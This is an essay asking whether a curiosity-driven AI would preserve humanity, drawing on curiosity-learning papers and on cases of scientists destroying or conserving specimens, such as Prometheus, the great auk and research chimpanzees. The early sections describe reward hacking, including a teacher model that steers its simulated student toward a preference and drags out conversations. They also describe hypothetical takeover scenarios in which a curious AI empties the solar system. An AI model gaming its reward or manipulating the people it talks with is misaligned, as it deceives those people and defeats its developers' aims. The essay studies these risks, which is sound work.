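In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model as an agent in a text-based world, where it could pick up objects and grow plants and animals. It had 25,000 goals to choose from. Of these, 80 percent were impossible and 0.1 percent involved growing carnivores, the hardest task. The agent estimated its chance of success at each goal and chose goals in proportion to how much that estimate had recently changed. After 500,000 attempts, it succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in every category of possible goals. Agents that chose goals at random did not reach this level.

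The agent did this by moving on from whatever it had mastered. A goal scores close to zero if the agent always or never achieves it, because its success rate isn't changing. The agent returned to such goals mainly through random choices, which by the end made up a fifth of all its choices.

Those random choices mattered. After 50,000 attempts in one run, the agent had mastered picking things up and growing plants and was making no progress on anything else. It could still learn to grow animals, but those goals looked as unpromising as the impossible ones, so without random choices it would have had no particular reason to try them.

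Schmidhuber's ideal agent maximizes the total reward it expects over the rest of its life, so it would keep a system that it expected to learn from later. That ideal cannot be computed exactly, and Gaven and colleagues note that most practical methods use past progress as a stand-in for future progress. Such a method leaves out the quasi-option value of a system that the agent can learn from only later. In the game, the agent could return to the goals it had neglected, but an agent with the power to destroy what bored it could lose a great deal that it might have learned later.

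### Rewards for knowing

Developers now use curiosity to train language models too. *CDE* (2025) reports that curiosity bonuses made models consistently more accurate on difficult mathematics problems. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to be curious about its conversation partner. The model played a teacher, and a second model played a student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. A third model read the conversation and estimated the probability of each preference.

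One version of the teacher received a reward whenever the estimated probability of the student's true preference rose. It adapted to the student better than a teacher trained without curiosity in 75 percent of comparisons. If the estimate starts at one half, this teacher can get a total reward of at most one half from a student, however long they talk. Another version received a reward at every turn based on how high the probability already was. Ten turns of near certainty would give that teacher a total reward of almost five, and it learned to prolong conversations, which made them worse.

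An agent rewarded for learning has a reason to move on from its subject, while one rewarded for what it already knows has a reason to keep the subject around. The second agent may still not preserve the subject as it is, because it can also raise its reward by making the subject easier to know.

Wan and colleagues saw something like this when they rewarded a teacher for the third model's certainty, whether or not its guess was right. In one conversation, a student said that they loved stories. The teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning "too" and suggested experiments, and the student soon claimed to learn best by doing things. Compared with the teacher trained without curiosity, this teacher adapted better to 96 percent of the students who preferred hands-on activities but to only 0.5 percent of those who preferred stories. Wan and colleagues attributed much of this to the main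 reward for teaching quality, which did not depend on the student's preference.

Scott Alexander had imagined a much larger version of this failure in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). In his scenario, developers reward an AI whenever it acts curious and punish it whenever it doesn't. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. But it might have learned to want to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve that by emptying the solar system, because there would be nothing left that it didn't know.

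Other definitions of curiosity would fit the same behavior. If the AI was curious only about things that already exist, it might stop people from having children, because children would add complications. If it measured interest by mathematical complexity, it might want to replace humans with random noise, which is more complex. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something people would find very boring but that scores extremely well.

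The experiments support Alexander on two of these. The agent in front of the noisy TV preferred noise, and the teacher rewarded for certainty simplified its student. Rewarding compression progress avoids both mistakes. Emptying the solar system wouldn't shorten the agent's description of what it had already seen, and watching the empty space afterwards would teach it nothing. But this only helps if developers can give an AI that exact goal. Alexander's main point is that they can't, because training rewards behavior, and many different goals produce the same behavior until the AI is powerful enough to act on the differences.

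### Would a civilization stay interesting?

The best argument that a curious agent would preserve a civilization applies to open-ended learners, which keep looking for new things to learn instead of mastering a fixed set of tasks. Such an agent should value anything that keeps producing new things to learn. People keep inventing languages, technologies and forms of government, so an agent studying people might never finish.

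*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a television showing an endless series of new images could hold a novelty-seeking agent forever, so this reply needs more than novelty. It works better if the agent seeks compression progress, which requires new regularities. Suppose the agent records 1,000 binary digits a year about a civilization. It can already predict 600 of them, 300 are pure chance, and 100 follow a rule it hasn't found, so it needs 400 bits to store the year's record. If it finds the rule and can write it down in 10 bits, it needs only 310 bits and earns a reward of 90 for the bits saved. If the civilization produces a new rule every year, the agent can earn that reward every year. If the civilization only repeats old rules, the agent earns nothing, even though it still can't predict 300 digits a year.

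So the formula allows an agent to stay interested in a civilization as long as people keep doing new kinds of things. How long they could do so depends partly on how well the agent generalizes, because fewer things are new to an agent that generalizes better. Gaven and colleagues' agent could predict its success at goals it had never seen, with an average error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it recognized them as similar to familiar ones. A superintelligence with a good general theory of how societies change might likewise recognize a new form of government as similar to ones it already understood. If the theory failed, though, the agent would have something to learn again.

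Schmidhuber's agent also loses interest in a system when it can learn about something else with less effort. It is rewarded as much for creating data with new regularities as for finding them, and Schmidhuber compares it to an artist as well as a scientist. Patel's objection to Musk therefore applies here too. If an artificial world yielded 200 bits a year from the same resources, the agent would do better to build it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, Schmidhuber said he expects AIs to find each other more interesting than us in the long run.

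The agent might not even need the civilization to keep learning about it. Its reward depends on how well it compresses its stored past, and it can work on that without new observations. A large archive could give it enough to study long after the people were gone. Living people would add only the chance to see what humanity does next, which Musk emphasizes.

Even an agent that preserved people to study them would have no reason to leave them in peace if it could learn more from wars and famines.

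## Specimens destroyed for study and samples held back

Scientists have often had the power to use up what they were studying. Sometimes they did, and sometimes they stored it for decades so that others could learn more from it. Their choices are some evidence of how a curious agent treats a subject that can't resist, though scientists also have laws, colleagues and consciences, which an AI might lack.

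### A tree and a clam

In the summer of 1964, the geographer Donald Currey was trying to date the debris that ice age glaciers had left below Wheeler Peak in Nevada. Bristlecone pines grew on the debris, so it had to be at least as old as the oldest tree. The widths of their rings also recorded good and bad growing seasons over thousands of years. According to the National Park Service's *The Prometheus Story*, the US Forest Service let Currey take cores from many of the trees. He believed one of them, which local mountaineers called Prometheus, was well over 4,000 years old. With the Forest Service's permission, he had it cut down. It had 4,862 rings, and since a bristlecone may not grow a ring in a harsh year, it was probably about 4,900 years old. No older tree was known at the time.

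Currey therefore knew that the tree was ancient, but not that it held the record. He also knew of a gentler method, using an increment borer, a hollow drill that removes a thin core and leaves the tree alive. Accounts differ on why he didn't rely on it. The borer may have broken or been too short, or he may have wanted a full cross section. In a 2001 documentary quoted in the National Parks Conservation Association's *Prometheus Found*, Currey said that "the normal approach to coring the tree wasn't working." Researchers had dated Methuselah, a Californian bristlecone of nearly the same age, from a core, and that tree is still alive.

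The National Park Service credits Prometheus with adding to climate data and to the knowledge behind carbon dating. Other trees could probably have supplied much of this. Prometheus was the 114th tree Currey sampled in the county, and even a partial core would have given him a minimum age for the ground it grew on. Felling it destroyed little information, though. Visitors to the Great Basin Visitor Center can still count the rings on a slab of the trunk. Later scientists lost only the rings Prometheus would have grown after it was cut, and neighboring trees are still growing new ones.

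The public considered felling the tree Prometheus a large mistake, though it was a small one if only information mattered. High Country News' *Why a scientist cut down the oldest living tree* describes a worldwide reaction that was instrumental in creating Great Basin National Park. People were angry about more than the lost data, and a purely curious agent would have no reason to share the rest of their anger.

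The clam nicknamed Ming died in 2006, after researchers from Bangor University in Wales dredged it from the seabed off Iceland. They were studying the climate of the past 1,000 years. Ming's species, the ocean quahog, adds a ring to its shell each year, and the rings record conditions in the sea. Scientists know the year of a shell's outermost ring only if they caught the clam alive. They can then match its ring pattern to those of older and older dead shells, which extends the dated record far beyond the life of any one clam. In 2013 Paul Butler of Bangor and his colleagues published a 1,357-year record for the waters north of Iceland.

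Ming was one of 200 specimens, according to The Week's *Meet Ming*, and it died when the researchers froze it. They knew that quahogs could live a very long time, but not that this one was exceptional. Their first count, made at the hinge, gave about 405 years. The rings there are well protected but squeezed into a few millimeters, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *World's oldest clam killed by scientists at 507 years old*. In ScienceNordic's *New record*, Butler said that the team had perhaps published too hastily and was now certain of the new figure, 507.

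Headlines around the world blamed the researchers for the death of Ming, the clam. Larson (2013) replied in *Oldest Clam Consternation Overblown* that they hadn't killed it just to learn its age. The rings are visible on the outside of the shell, but its curve makes them hard to measure, so nobody could have known how old Ming was in time to spare it.

Ming was almost certainly not the oldest clam in the sea. If a million quahogs live off Iceland, a random catch of 200 has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including the oldest. Bangor University said in *Clam found to be over 500 years old* (2013) that its researchers limited the number of live clams they took to minimize the effect on the population. The researchers also pointed out that people catch and eat the same species every day.

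The Bangor team did nothing wrong under the keep-or-use rule, because it learned a lot and left the population almost as it was. But it killed the individuals it studied, and a curious AI could likewise preserve humanity while killing the people it studies.

### The last great auks

The great auk was a flightless seabird that probably once numbered in the millions around the North Atlantic. European sailors began killing it in large numbers for food around 1500, and commercial hunters later killed it for its feathers. By the early 19th century, the last few bred on rocks off southwestern Iceland. One of those rocks sank in a volcanic eruption in 1830, and the birds that nested there moved to the island of Eldey. By then the species was so rare that museums and private collectors wanted its skins and eggs.

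Hunters raided Eldey several times between 1830 and 1841, and then nobody recorded a capture for three years. Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2017) write in *An ‛Aukward' Tale* that Carl Siemsen then commissioned an expedition to look for any remaining birds. In June 1844 the crew found two and killed both. The expedition's leader sold them to another buyer, and they ended up with an apothecary in Reykjavik, who skinned them and sent the skins and organs to Denmark. No one has reliably recorded a breeding pair since.

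Collectors knew the bird was rare. William Proctor, who kept the bird collection at Durham University, had gone to Iceland in 1833 and 1837, partly to look for great auks, and had not seen one. But hardly anyone at the time believed that a species could vanish, as Pálsson explains in *How an Icelandic Bird Led to the Discovery of Human-Caused Extinction*. The naturalist Carl Linnaeus had ruled it out a century earlier. In 1858 the English naturalists John Wolley and Alfred Newton interviewed Icelanders who had hunted the bird. Pálsson told McNamara, in *'It was clearly a human assault on the species'*, that these people imagined the remaining birds were nesting in the Faroes or Greenland. People who believe that will not see killing two birds as irreversible, so they will not consider the quasi-option value of sparing them.

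The expedition produced very little knowledge. Someone could have watched the pair, drawn them and described how they lived, but the crew had come for skins. About 80 mounted skins survive, and they don't show how a great auk moved. Wolley and Newton learned that from Icelanders who imitated it. The London Review of Books' *The Last of Its Kind* describes one man turning his head from side to side and then running across the room with tiny steps. Taxidermists who had never seen a living great auk had to guess at its posture. In 1912, about sixty years after anyone could have checked against a living bird, the editors of an American bird journal asked an artist to correct the position of a great auk's wings.

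Later scientists learned more from the remains. In *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019) compared mitochondrial DNA from 41 birds and found no evidence that the species was in danger before intensive hunting began. In their simulations, a population of two million survived the loss of 180,000 birds a year, but died out within 350 years in every run when hunters took 210,000 birds and about 26,000 eggs a year. Thirty-five of the 41 DNA sequences came from old bones, so geneticists could have learned nearly all of this without the last pair.

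### How rarity raises the price

Hunters usually stop before they have killed the last animal, because each one costs more to find as the number falls. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, show how this protection can fail if buyers pay more for rarer animals. They start from a standard model of hunting in which catching one animal costs

c/(qx),

where x is the number of animals left, c is the cost of a unit of hunting effort, and q measures how easy the animals are to catch. Hunters carry on while the price is higher than this cost. At a fixed price p they stop making a profit when x falls to c/(pq), and the species survives. Courchamp and colleagues then let the price rise as x falls. If the price of the last few animals is always higher than the cost of finding them, hunting never becomes unprofitable.

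Suppose catching a bird costs £11,000 divided by the number left. Ordinary buyers pay £11 per bird however many are left, while collectors pay £10 plus a premium of £1,000,000 divided by the square of the number left.

| Birds left | Cost of catching one | Ordinary price | Collectors' price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | £5.50 | £11 | £10.25 |
| 1,000 | £11 | £11 | £11 |
| 500 | £22 | £11 | £14 |
| 100 | £110 | £11 | £110 |
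| 50 | £220 | £11 | £410 |

If only ordinary buyers exist, hunting becomes unprofitable when the population falls to 1,000 birds. At 500, hunters would still lose money even with collectors buying, so the population could recover. Below 100, collectors make hunting profitable again, and the profit grows with every bird killed. Something else has to push the population below 100 first. For the great auk, it was centuries of hunting for food and feathers.

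Courchamp and colleagues call the great auk only a "possible example" of this spiral, since nobody can now measure how demand changed as the bird grew scarce. They do have evidence of higher prices for rarer species. Villagers in Papua New Guinea were paid more for rare butterflies than for common ones, even after correcting for size. In 2009 Angulo and Courchamp tested whether people value rarity by offering slideshows of rare and common species on a website. More visitors chose the rare species, and visitors generally waited longer for that slideshow.

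Scientific attention can lead people to hunt a rare species more. After biologists described a turtle from the small Indonesian island of Roti, it became known as a rarity in the pet trade, prices reached $2,000, and hunters nearly wiped it out in the wild. Official protection can have the same effect. Courchamp and colleagues looked at 133 species that had moved into the strictest category of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife. Smugglers had traded 89 of them, and for 23 of those, illegal trade peaked around the time of the change.

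In the sample-size formula, each remaining subject also becomes more valuable as the number falls, but the agent learns from living subjects, so the higher value is a reason to keep them alive. Collectors wanted the great auk's skin, and a museum that left an auk alone would probably have lost it to another museum. Someone who owned every great auk would have had a reason to breed them. A single AI in control of the Earth would be in that owner's position, but several AIs competing for the same people might behave more like the museums.

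### The dispute over voucher specimens

Biologists still sometimes kill animals from very small populations. To show that they have found a new species, or rediscovered one thought extinct, they traditionally collect a voucher specimen, usually a dead animal that others can examine. Joyce Havstad, who reviews the practice in *Let Me Tell You 'Bout the Birds and the Bee-Mimicking Flies* (2019), once heard a museum scientist discuss what to do on finding an ivory-billed woodpecker, a species nobody has collected since 1925. The scientist said "I would kill it" and called the decision "not even an ethical issue."

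In April 2014 the environmental ethicist Ben Minteer and three colleagues objected in the journal Science to a "strong and widespread impulse to procure specimens" of rare or rediscovered species, in a passage that The American Scholar's *When to Say No* quotes. They argued that collecting can make extinction more likely when a population is small and isolated. ASU News' *ASU researchers urge use of alternative ID methods for endangered species* reports that they wanted biologists to combine sharp photographs, sound recordings and DNA from swabs of the mouth or skin instead.

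Science published two replies in May, one of them signed by Luiz Rocha and more than a hundred other scientists. The replies argued that voucher collecting poses no special risk to vulnerable populations and that nothing can fully replace a specimen. The second reply added that curators constantly struggle to persuade field biologists to collect at all.

A shrike from Somalia had already been a test case for whether records could replace a dead specimen. Edmund Smith, a British biologist working on tsetse fly control, saw a black and white bird in 1988 that he couldn't identify, and a local conservationist named Amir trapped it the following January. Smith asked a bird conservation organization in Cambridge whether scientists would accept the find without a dead specimen. Its acting director told him to photograph, film, record and measure the bird, take blood if possible, and not kill it.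 An airline then lost the frozen blood, so geneticists used dried smears and molted feathers. After more than 14 months in captivity, the bird was released in a nature reserve about 175 kilometers from where Amir had caught it. Tsetse control had opened up the thickets near its old home to farming and grazing.

The team named the bird as a new species in 1991, to loud objections. A 2008 genetic study, which shared an author with the original description, concluded that it was only a color variant of a known species. The mistake came to light without anyone having killed the bird, though defenders of collecting can point out that nobody could go back and examine its body.

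Many questions do require a physical specimen, and *Specimen collection is essential for modern science* (Nachman, Beckman and colleagues, 2023) lists some of them. Researchers compared the weight and thickness of birds' eggshells with the chemicals in them and discovered that the pesticide DDT thinned the shells, which photographs could not have shown. When a new hantavirus appeared in the American Southwest in 1993, scientists traced its origin and spread with tissues stored in two museums. About 86 percent of species have no scientific description, and conservation bodies normally can't assess a species until it has one. Nachman and colleagues also argue that scientists a century from now will use whole specimens in ways nobody can yet imagine.

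Byrne (2023) replied in *Response to "Specimen collection is essential for modern science"* that living animals sometimes provide better data. For instance, swabs detect disease more accurately in live animals than in those preserved in formalin. Byrne's main complaint was that Nachman and colleagues had left out the ethics of killing. *Declining growth of natural history collections fails future generations* (2022) makes an ethical argument for collecting more, which is that if knowledge justifies killing specimens, scientists must also answer for the knowledge they lose by not collecting.

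With future technology, biologists could answer many questions using a preserved body that they couldn't answer using a photograph, but they could answer even more using a living population, if it survives, so the prospect of better technology doesn't settle whether to collect. Suppose a body would add S to what biologists can learn from photographs and swabs, the living population is worth V, and taking one animal raises the probability of extinction by d. Collecting is worthwhile only if S is greater than dV. If V is 1,000 times S, the added risk must be below 0.1 percentage points. Taking one beetle out of a million easily meets that condition, while taking one frog out of the last ten probably doesn't. If the frogs will die out whatever anyone does, V is small and the case for taking a specimen is strong.

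This explains some of the disagreement, since curators tend to think of ordinary populations and conservation biologists of the smallest ones. The number of animals taken also matters. *On specimen killing in the era of conservation crisis* (2017) says that killing one animal will probably not push any species toward extinction, but warns that pitfall traps can catch hundreds within a few days. Havstad thinks no single rule will fit every case. The international code for naming animals lets biologists abstain from collecting when it risks extinction, but recommends that they be prepared to explain why. Havstad would ask the same of those who do collect. Biologists have not settled the argument, and *Insect education and outreach* (2026) describes a similar dispute over killing insects for teaching.

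### Samples kept for better instruments

Museums once paid hunters to kill great auks, but now take great care with the specimens. In 2017 Thomas and colleagues matched a skin in Brussels to the organs of the last male, and suggested that the last female's skin might be in Cincinnati. To test this, staff drilled through the base of the mount and cut a sliver from the underside of a foot, according to Cincinnati Museum Center's *Mystery Solved* (2025). The museum announced in *Cincinnati specimen helps solve 180-year-old extinction mystery* (2025) that the DNA matched the last female's.

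NASA has left some of its Moon samples untouched. The six Apollo landings brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, and in 1972 nobody knew when more would come. That December, the Apollo 17 astronauts Gene Cernan and Harrison Schmitt drove a double tube into the floor of a lunar valley and sealed the lower half in a vacuum container. NASA kept the container sealed until 2022. By then scientists could map the soil in three dimensions with X-rays before taking it out, and they had built equipment to capture any gas inside.

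Research on the other samples had shown why waiting could be worthwhile. For decades, most scientists thought the Moon rocks were almost completely dry. In 2008, a team using more sensitive instruments found water inside tiny beads of volcanic glass that Apollo astronauts had collected. A scientist who had used up those beads in 1972 would have learned less from them and left nothing for the later team.

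NASA planned this kind of reserve for its sample of the asteroid Bennu. In September 2023, the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft delivered 121.6 grams of material, about twice the mission's target. NASA set aside at least 70 percent for later research, including by scientists not yet born. The mission's own team could use up to a quarter, which was enough for it to report in January 2025 that the material contained 14 of the 20 amino acids that life on Earth uses to make proteins.

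Geneticists who study ancient people usually have to grind up some bone to extract DNA. Many laboratories prefer the petrous bone, a dense part of the skull around the inner ear, because it often yields the most DNA. In 2021 Songül Alpaslan-Roodenberg and more than 60 other scholars published five guidelines for this work in Nature. Researchers should obey local regulations, write a detailed plan before they start, minimize damage to the remains, make their data available so that others can check the results, and consult the people with a stake in the study. The guidelines also encourage scientists to document a bone, for example with a scan, before they cut into it, which reduces what is lost. Sharing data also reduces the need to cut again.

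Waiting has also helped in this field. In 2023 Elena Essel and colleagues recovered human DNA from a roughly 20,000-year-old deer-tooth pendant by soaking it in a warm solution, without drilling it. An earlier laboratory would have had to damage the pendant to look for DNA.

People hold samples back most readily when they know the supply is finite. The Bangor researchers had no reason to reserve particular quahogs because the sea held many more, and the great auk's hunters believed there were many more of their birds too. People also have to expect that methods will improve. Currey had a practical reason to wait for a longer borer, but a dealer in 1844 had no indication that anyone would one day determine a bird's ancestry from its heart.

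How hard something is to keep matters as much. A sealed tube of lunar soil takes up part of a cabinet, and nobody wants the soil for anything else. Great auks needed an island and protection from everyone who could sell them. Waiting may also be impossible, as when archaeologists must excavate a site before builders destroy it.

Finally, someone has to represent later users. NASA's curators decide who may have a sample and how much, and a scientist who wants more has to justify the request. Nobody had that job on Eldey. An AI that planned far ahead might not need a curator, because it would be the later user itself. But an AI that valued a subject by how much it had recently learned from it, as practical curiosity programs often do, would badly need one.

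Even a good curator might protect only a sample. NASA's rules cover what is in the cabinets, not the Moon.

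## Chimpanzees in laboratories and at field sites

The Moon is in no danger of being used up, so NASA has only its samples to protect. Scientists have had both captive and wild chimpanzees to study, while other people hunted the wild ones and cleared their forests. Musk has suggested that a superintelligence may treat people as people treat chimpanzees, and he finds it reassuring that people have not eliminated chimpanzees.

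Before founding xAI, Musk drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same comparison. In an interview described in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them all into "a very small habitat." He said that some live in zoos and that even their jungles are rather like big cages. He called this one possible outcome for humanity.

Both descriptions are fair. Wild chimpanzees survive, probably well over 100,000 of them, in a shrinking part of Africa's forests. The argument from curiosity depends on why they survive, and whether they would have done worse if no scientist had found them interesting.

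### Why American laboratories gave them up

Medical researchers wanted chimpanzees because the animals are so much like people. At first, laboratories took them from the wild in Africa, where hunters often shot a mother to get her infant. Later, laboratories bred their own. The Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) reports that 937 chimpanzees were available for research in the United States that year. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had funded 110 projects on chimpanzees in the previous decade, 44 of them on hepatitis.

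The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, studied the question because of a dispute over 176 chimpanzees in Alamogordo, New Mexico. Their facility did not allow invasive research. In 2010 NIH announced that it would move them to a research center, which would save $2 million a year and make them available for invasive experiments. Animal rights activists, primate experts and the state's governor objected. After three senators asked for an independent study, NIH suspended the move and commissioned one.

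The Institute of Medicine's committee proposed that NIH allow biomedical research on chimpanzees only if no other suitable model was available, the research could not ethically be done on people, and not using chimpanzees would significantly slow or prevent important progress against a life-threatening or debilitating condition. By this standard, the committee found most biomedical use of chimpanzees at the time unnecessary. The two possible exceptions were a few monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made proteins used as drugs) that were already in development and might still need testing on chimpanzees, and a vaccine to prevent hepatitis C, on which the committee split evenly.

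Better substitutes explain much of this result. The committee said it had relied largely on progress with other primates, genetically modified mice, cell cultures, computer methods and trials in people. By 2011 only 53 of NIH's more than 94,000 active projects used chimpanzees. The committee also exempted research on stored samples from its conditions, so geneticists could continue to compare chimpanzee and human DNA without using another animal. In the terms of the keep-or-use rule, the living animals now had little residual information value for medicine.

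But the availability of substitutes can't explain the committee's standard. Suppose an experiment would take four years with chimpanzees and five with mice. An agent that cared only about knowledge would use the chimpanzees if the year saved was worth more than their extra cost. The committee would allow their use only if the delay was significant and the disease serious. Ethics was outside its assignment, but it insisted on considering it, and it excluded cost. It reasoned that chimpanzees' closeness to humans makes them uniquely valuable for some research and also requires a stronger justification for using them. A curious AI might find people valuable to study because they resembled something it cared about, such as alien minds, without concluding that it needed a stronger justification for using them.

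When the report came out, NIH Director Francis Collins gave both reasons: new methods had provided alternatives in several areas, and chimpanzees deserved "special consideration and respect" (Collins 2011, *Statement by NIH Director Dr. Francis Collins*). In 2013 NIH decided to retire 310 of its chimpanzees and keep 50 in reserve (Mohney 2015, *NIH Says It's Retiring All Research Chimpanzees*).

NIH kept the reserve of 50 chimpanzees because the committee had warned that a new disease might be impossible to study in any other model. The reserve preserved the option of using chimpanzees again, much as NASA's sealed tubes preserved the option of using better instruments. But in the next two and a half years NIH approved no new biomedical project on chimpanzees. In June 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service also classified captive chimpanzees as endangered, so researchers needed a permit for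 any work that could harm them, and NIH knew of nobody who had applied for one. That November, NIH (2015) gave up the reserve, citing these changes and the much lower demand. In Scientific American's *NIH to Retire All Research Chimpanzees*, Collins called the decision the natural next step in a five-year effort to weigh the benefits and risks of such research.

European governments had acted earlier, and the timing of their bans helps separate the two causes. The British government decided in 1997 that experiments on great apes were unethical because of the animals' mental and behavioral characteristics. This reason was purely moral, but the decision stopped no experiments, because no British scientist had used a great ape under the animal research law in force since 1986. The European Union banned research on great apes in 2010, six years after the last facility there that housed chimpanzees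 had stopped all research. It made an exception for dangerous human diseases that researchers could not study any other way. The Netherlands still had chimpanzee research under way when it passed its ban in 2003, and it let scientists finish experiments they had begun toward a hepatitis C vaccine, the subject that later divided the American committee.

Moral concern led governments to demand a strong reason for using chimpanzees, and scientists seldom had one because substitutes were available. Nobody knows how many of these bans would have passed if finding a cure for a common disease had still required chimpanzees. The Dutch exemption and the American committee's split suggest that the moral concern was weaker where the information was hardest to replace.

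Moral concern matters more in explaining what happened to the animals afterwards. Chimpanzees can live for decades after their last experiment, and an agent that wanted only knowledge would have no reason to feed them. NIH sent its chimpanzees to Chimp Haven, a sanctuary in Louisiana, and later reported that it had moved 203 there since 2015. It also continued to support research on other primates. Monkeys were among the substitutes that had made chimpanzees unnecessary, so the same scientific progress increased the use of monkeys.

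In 1995, however, NIH stopped breeding the chimpanzees it owned or supported, and in 2007 it extended the moratorium indefinitely. Forecasters expected the federally funded research population to "largely cease to exist" by 2037. Researchers had kept a breeding colony only as long as they expected to need more animals.

### What a research station protects

Field scientists need chimpanzees that are alive and behaving naturally, so their curiosity should protect the animals better than laboratory scientists' curiosity does. Researchers who follow apes through a forest every day also deter poachers, who avoid places where someone might see them. The argument from curiosity doesn't include this second protection.

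Much of the evidence comes from Taï National Park in Ivory Coast, where researchers began getting chimpanzees used to people in 1982. Sophie Köndgen and her team surveyed the park and published their results in 2008. They found far more chimpanzees around the research site and a nearby tourist site than they expected in places so easy for poachers to reach, according to the Max Planck Society's *Great Apes endangered by human viruses*. In 2011 Geneviève Campbell and colleagues compared the research area with similar forest next to it. They encountered more monkeys and small antelopes in the research area and found fewer signs of poaching there.

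This might only mean that scientists choose places with plenty of animals, so what happens when they leave is better evidence. Another project at Taï, which studies monkeys, has left its station unstaffed on only one day in 30 years, because of fighting in neighboring Liberia. Poachers killed 18 endangered monkeys that day, according to Ohio State University's *Protecting endangered monkeys from poachers, habitat loss* (2024).

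A station in Cameroon closed for much longer. Dehaudt, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Thirty years of arboreal wildlife trends in an African rainforest*, used monthly counts of 12 tree-dwelling species of primates, hornbills and parrots around it. Ten of the 12 became more common between 1995 and 1999, when the station was new. It closed in 1999, and by 2017 many species were scarcer. The station reopened that year, but the return of observers was not enough for numbers to recover. No species had increased by 2024, and many had declined further. Commercial hunting had grown in the meantime, and hunters had begun to replace snares with guns, which kill more animals in the trees. Dehaudt and colleagues had no comparable forest without a station, so they could not tell how much worse things might have been without one.

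Eppley, Reuter and colleagues (2024), in *Tropical field stations yield high conservation return on investment*, surveyed the leaders of tropical field stations that host primate research, and 157 stations in 56 countries responded. At more than 80 percent of them, the leaders reported better habitat and less hunting. Station leaders have an interest in reporting such benefits, but Eppley and colleagues also measured the loss of forest cover, which doesn't depend on the leaders' opinions. They found almost 18 percent less deforestation near stations, and 22 percent less in Africa. Some of the difference may still come from where scientists prefer to work.

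Research stations can help wildlife even in areas with no official protection. *Deterring poaching in western Tanzania* covers four years at a chimpanzee study site in one such area. The researchers found more snares and fewer mammals the farther they went from their base.

The protected areas are small, though. Eppley and colleagues estimated that each station directly affects about 130 square kilometers around it. Taï National Park covers 5,363 square kilometers, so a typical station there would protect about 2 percent of it. Scott McGraw, who helps run the monkey project at Taï, hears gunshots around the station every day and finds that animal density drops sharply just outside the main study area.

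To protect apes over a larger area, governments need guards. In *Lack of conservation effort rapidly increases African great ape extinction risk*, Tranquilli, Abedi-Lartey and colleagues collected records from 1990 to 2009 for 109 parks, reserves and other managed areas in 16 African countries. All had apes at the start, and in 14 the apes later disappeared or nearly did. They then checked how well four kinds of effort predicted whether the apes survived. They scored each with the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. A lower score is better, and statisticians usually treat a gap of ten as strong evidence for the lower-scoring model.

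| Years with | Score |
|---|---|
| A conservation organization | 41.15 |
| Law enforcement guards | 42.18 |
| Tourism | 48.65 |
| A research station | 53.40 |

Apes survived better where there was a research station, but research was the weakest of the four predictors. The comparison is rough because the same areas tended to have all four, and a research station may attract the guards and organizations that then provide most of the protection. Even so, if Tranquilli and colleagues are right, law enforcement protects apes better than research does.

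### The illnesses observers brought

In May 1999 all 32 members of one chimpanzee community at Taï began to cough, sneeze and breathe heavily, and six died. Between then and 2009, six more outbreaks struck the two other communities that researchers had accustomed to people, and four of these were also fatal, according to *An ounce of prevention is better*.

Köndgen's team tested tissue from dead chimpanzees and found two human viruses, respiratory syncytial virus and metapneumovirus, which in people mostly endanger infants. The strains were closely related to ones then circulating as far away as China and Argentina, so people had probably brought them to the forest recently. From older observations and changes in the population, the team inferred that similar outbreaks might go back to 1986. If so, visitors had been infecting the animals for more than 20 years before anyone identified the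 viruses.

Goldberg (2008), in *Commentary on "Pandemic Human Viruses Cause Decline of Endangered Great Apes"*, called this an epidemiological "smoking gun" and noted that the deaths had become more severe as people observed the chimpanzees more intensively. He also asked why it had happened at Taï. Tourists had been visiting a chimpanzee community in Kibale National Park in Uganda since the early 1990s, yet it was still one of the largest and most robust on record. That community may have been lucky, or its members more resistant.

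Taï was not an isolated case. *Simultaneous outbreaks of respiratory disease in wild chimpanzees* names respiratory disease as the leading cause of illness and death among chimpanzees at Kibale and at Gombe in Tanzania, both of which scientists have studied for decades. *Common cold viruses circulating in children threaten wild chimpanzees* reports that between 8 and 17 percent of the chimpanzees died in four outbreaks at Gombe between 1968 and 1987. It traces the danger to adults who carry children's colds into the forest without symptoms, so sending home anyone with a cough isn't enough. Some of the apparent link with research may exist only because outbreaks in unobserved communities go unrecorded. Still, chimpanzees deep in a forest have few ways to catch a human infant's virus other than through research.

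The Max Planck Society reported that protection from poachers at Taï outweighed the deaths from human disease. Scientists involved in the research project there took part in that assessment. It also compares observed deaths with killings that did not happen, which are much harder to count. Still, poachers can kill all the animals in a forest, while most outbreaks left most of the animals alive.

Researchers can also reduce the risk once they know about it. Goldberg wanted everyone near the apes to wear masks and disinfect their boots, and thought scientists should vaccinate wild apes against the worst human viruses. He argued that scientists should stop thinking of the apes as untouched by people, since observers' germs were already part of the apes' environment. But the danger has continued. *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas* (2026) describes infections among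 gorillas accustomed to people in the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo.

These scientists wanted their subjects to live and had strong professional reasons to keep them healthy. A curious AI with the same motives could make the same kind of mistake if observing people changed or harmed them in ways it hadn't thought to check.

### Musk's comparison

The species as a whole has done much worse than the best-studied groups. Surveyors estimate chimpanzee numbers by counting the nests the animals build to sleep in. Counts from 20 sites covered about 25,000 of an estimated 35,000 western chimpanzees, the subspecies that lives at Taï. They showed significant declines at 12 of the sites over 24 years.

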